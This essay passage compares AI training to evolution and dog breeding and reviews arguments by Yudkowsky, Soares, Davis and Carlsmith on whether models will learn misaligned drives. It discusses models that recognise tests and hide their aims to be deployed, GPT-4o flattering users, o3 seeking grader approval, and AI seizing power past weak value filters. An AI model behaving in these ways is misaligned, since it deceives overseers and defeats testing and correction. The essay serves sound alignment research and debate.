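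Yet Yudkowsky and Soares think that the small size of the human genome may have made people more honest. A few genes couldn't encode complete rules for when lying is safe, so the easiest way to produce people who seemed trustworthy was to produce some who really cared about honesty. A large network could learn to be honest only where dishonesty would reduce its reward. This is speculative, since biologists are still debating how friendship and honesty evolved, but it shows why greater precision isn't automatically safer.

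It is easier to work out which behaviours training has strengthened when the criterion for reward is steadier. But developers reward different things at different stages, and an update can change the balance between these rewards, as it did when GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

The optimist in Davis's dialogue argues that an alien observer could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than the frequency of their genes. The pessimist replies that a sane alien could also predict the strange things language models will care about, but that the optimist can't. Developers can check their forecasts on smaller models first, however, so the forecasts can be useful without being perfect.

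Testing is probably the greatest advantage developers have over evolution. A beetle species that responds too readily to brown objects is not tested on bottles before people start throwing them away. Developers can test a model on similarly misleading inputs before release and retrain it if it responds badly. This works only for problems they think of or happen to find. If a model recognised the test and behaved well so that it would be deployed, retraining could teach it to hide its aims better.

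Human text gives language models a starting point that no animal had. It describes honesty and kindness, but also greed, revenge and the fear of death. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly warn that a model can predict what people say without sharing their motives, just as someone can predict a drunk's words without being drunk. Still, a model that can already represent kindness may need less training to act on it than one that has to discover it.

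### Herding dogs and bullying hens

AI developers choose both the training situations and what to reward, much as a breeder would, whereas natural selection had no breeder. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares AI training to dog breeding, and finds the result fairly reassuring. According to the essay, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression.

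Herding and pointing dogs show more precisely how breeding can alter a drive. A hunting wolf finds, stalks, chases, bites, kills and eats its prey. A border collie stares at, stalks and chases sheep, but a good one doesn't injure them by biting. A pointer stops earlier and stands still when it has found a bird. Breeders have kept the useful parts of the hunt and weakened the rest. This fits the evidence from mice that the steps of a hunt have partly separate controls in the brain.

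These dogs don't need to understand what the shepherd or hunter wants. Part of a hunt was good enough, so breeders didn't have to replace the old drive with a wish to move sheep efficiently. On a farm, a collie's drive serves a new purpose, and the dog's usefulness encourages people to breed from it. If the same dog lives in a suburb and tries to herd children or bicycles, its drive serves neither the new purpose nor the old one. Someone who had watched it only with sheep might not have predicted this.

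Breeding can also improve the measured trait without producing the animals the breeder wanted. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue gives two examples. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae instead of ones that bred less. When breeders picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that a careful breeder would have considered how a hen might outdo her neighbours. Both are right about the hens, but it is easier to foresee aggression in a coop than every strategy open to a capable AI.

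Gradient descent has some advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can't put the idea of a good companion into a dog's genes. Training can adjust every weight, and a language model can already describe what people want from a dog. The essay acknowledges that breeding kind, friendly dogs wouldn't guarantee good results at much higher intelligence, because superintelligent dogs might replace us with better owners.

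The essay's claim that developers have complete control over the reward is too strong. They can write any scoring rule, but they may not recognise good behaviour well enough to score it correctly. The essay mentions that a flattering assistant may sell well and still be bad for some users. Drexler's worry about systems that are too good at pleasing people fits his comparison of training to domestication.

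### Understanding what the designer wants

People, unlike squirrels, now understand natural selection, so they can show what happens when an agent learns which process shaped it and why. Dynomight reports that understanding where human aims come from reduced the desire to pursue them by "essentially zero". Most people who learn about evolutionary fitness also don't start trying to maximise it.

This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one important point, that knowing the criterion behind one's desires doesn't make one adopt it. A model could likewise describe perfectly what its developers want and still pursue something else.

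Evolution and AI training differ, however, in the order of learning. Humans had their desires long before anyone thought of fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to that concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text before developers reward them for being honest or helpful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that this makes such concepts more likely to shape the models' motives. The coin-seeking agents, by contrast, had to learn to recognise a coin and to value it at the same time.

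A model that understands what its developers want may also behave as they intend while pursuing a proxy, such as its grader's approval, which the late version of o3 sought. This understanding therefore makes the intended goal easier to learn, but it also makes good behaviour weaker evidence that the model has learned it.

### Must strange drives be dangerous?

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, thinks it quite plausible that AIs will have strange drives, but he disputes that this makes disaster nearly certain. An image classifier may recognise cats in an inhuman way and make mistakes no person would, yet still be reliable enough to use on new photographs.

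His main example compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts must differ somewhere, but they need not differ in a situation where lying would help an AI seize power. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about what counts as honest in odd cases without either being likely to commit fraud.

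Whether small differences matter depends partly on how the AI uses the concept. If it tries to fill the future with as much schmonesty as possible, it will seek extreme cases, where the two concepts may have little in common. If it only uses schmonesty to reject dishonest actions, a rough match may be enough. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for the second kind of AI, which follows instructions and refuses to seize power even if it doesn't share all human values. He adds that, on the usual argument, even an AI with perfect long-term values might take control to promote them.

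A strong goal can still defeat such a filter. Suppose that schmonesty wrongly allows one dishonest plan in 10,000. An AI that checks a single dishonest plan will almost always reject it. But if the AI is strongly driven toward a result that honesty forbids, and searches through 100,000 dishonest plans, it will find about ten that schmonesty allows. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. An absolute filter could make the AI useless, because almost any action risks breaking a rule, but the goal would override a filter that is too weak.

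The pessimist and the optimist in Davis's dialogue also disagree about how accurate an AI's motives must be. The pessimist supposes that humans will survive only if 100 bits of the AI's goals are specified correctly. If every combination were equally likely, the chance of getting them all right by luck would be about one in 10³⁰, so progress worth a few bits would hardly help. The optimist suspects that a much wider range of goals would let humans survive. Nobody has measured that range, and the 100 bits are only an illustration. Training on human text also makes some combinations far more likely than others.

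Yudkowsky and Soares reply that present-day success may not last, because a superintelligence would have more options and so would constantly face situations unlike its training. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but doubts that it is inevitable. He suggests that developers might raise a system's abilities while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He also complains that some researchers treat every case of bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence of danger, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour as evidence of safety.

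He also notes that models that misbehaved had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and not to pursue an alien goal. The security incidents that Anthropic later disclosed fit that description, but they also show that a model with a familiar goal can still be unsafe.

Carlsmith thinks testing could expose many strange drives, much as suitable tests could have shown that early humans didn't value reproduction for its own sake. But unlike those humans, a system that was hiding its aims would have a reason to deceive testers. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems whose drives nobody understands. He hopes that less capable AIs, which are easier to restrict and check, will help researchers find another way to build superintelligent systems.
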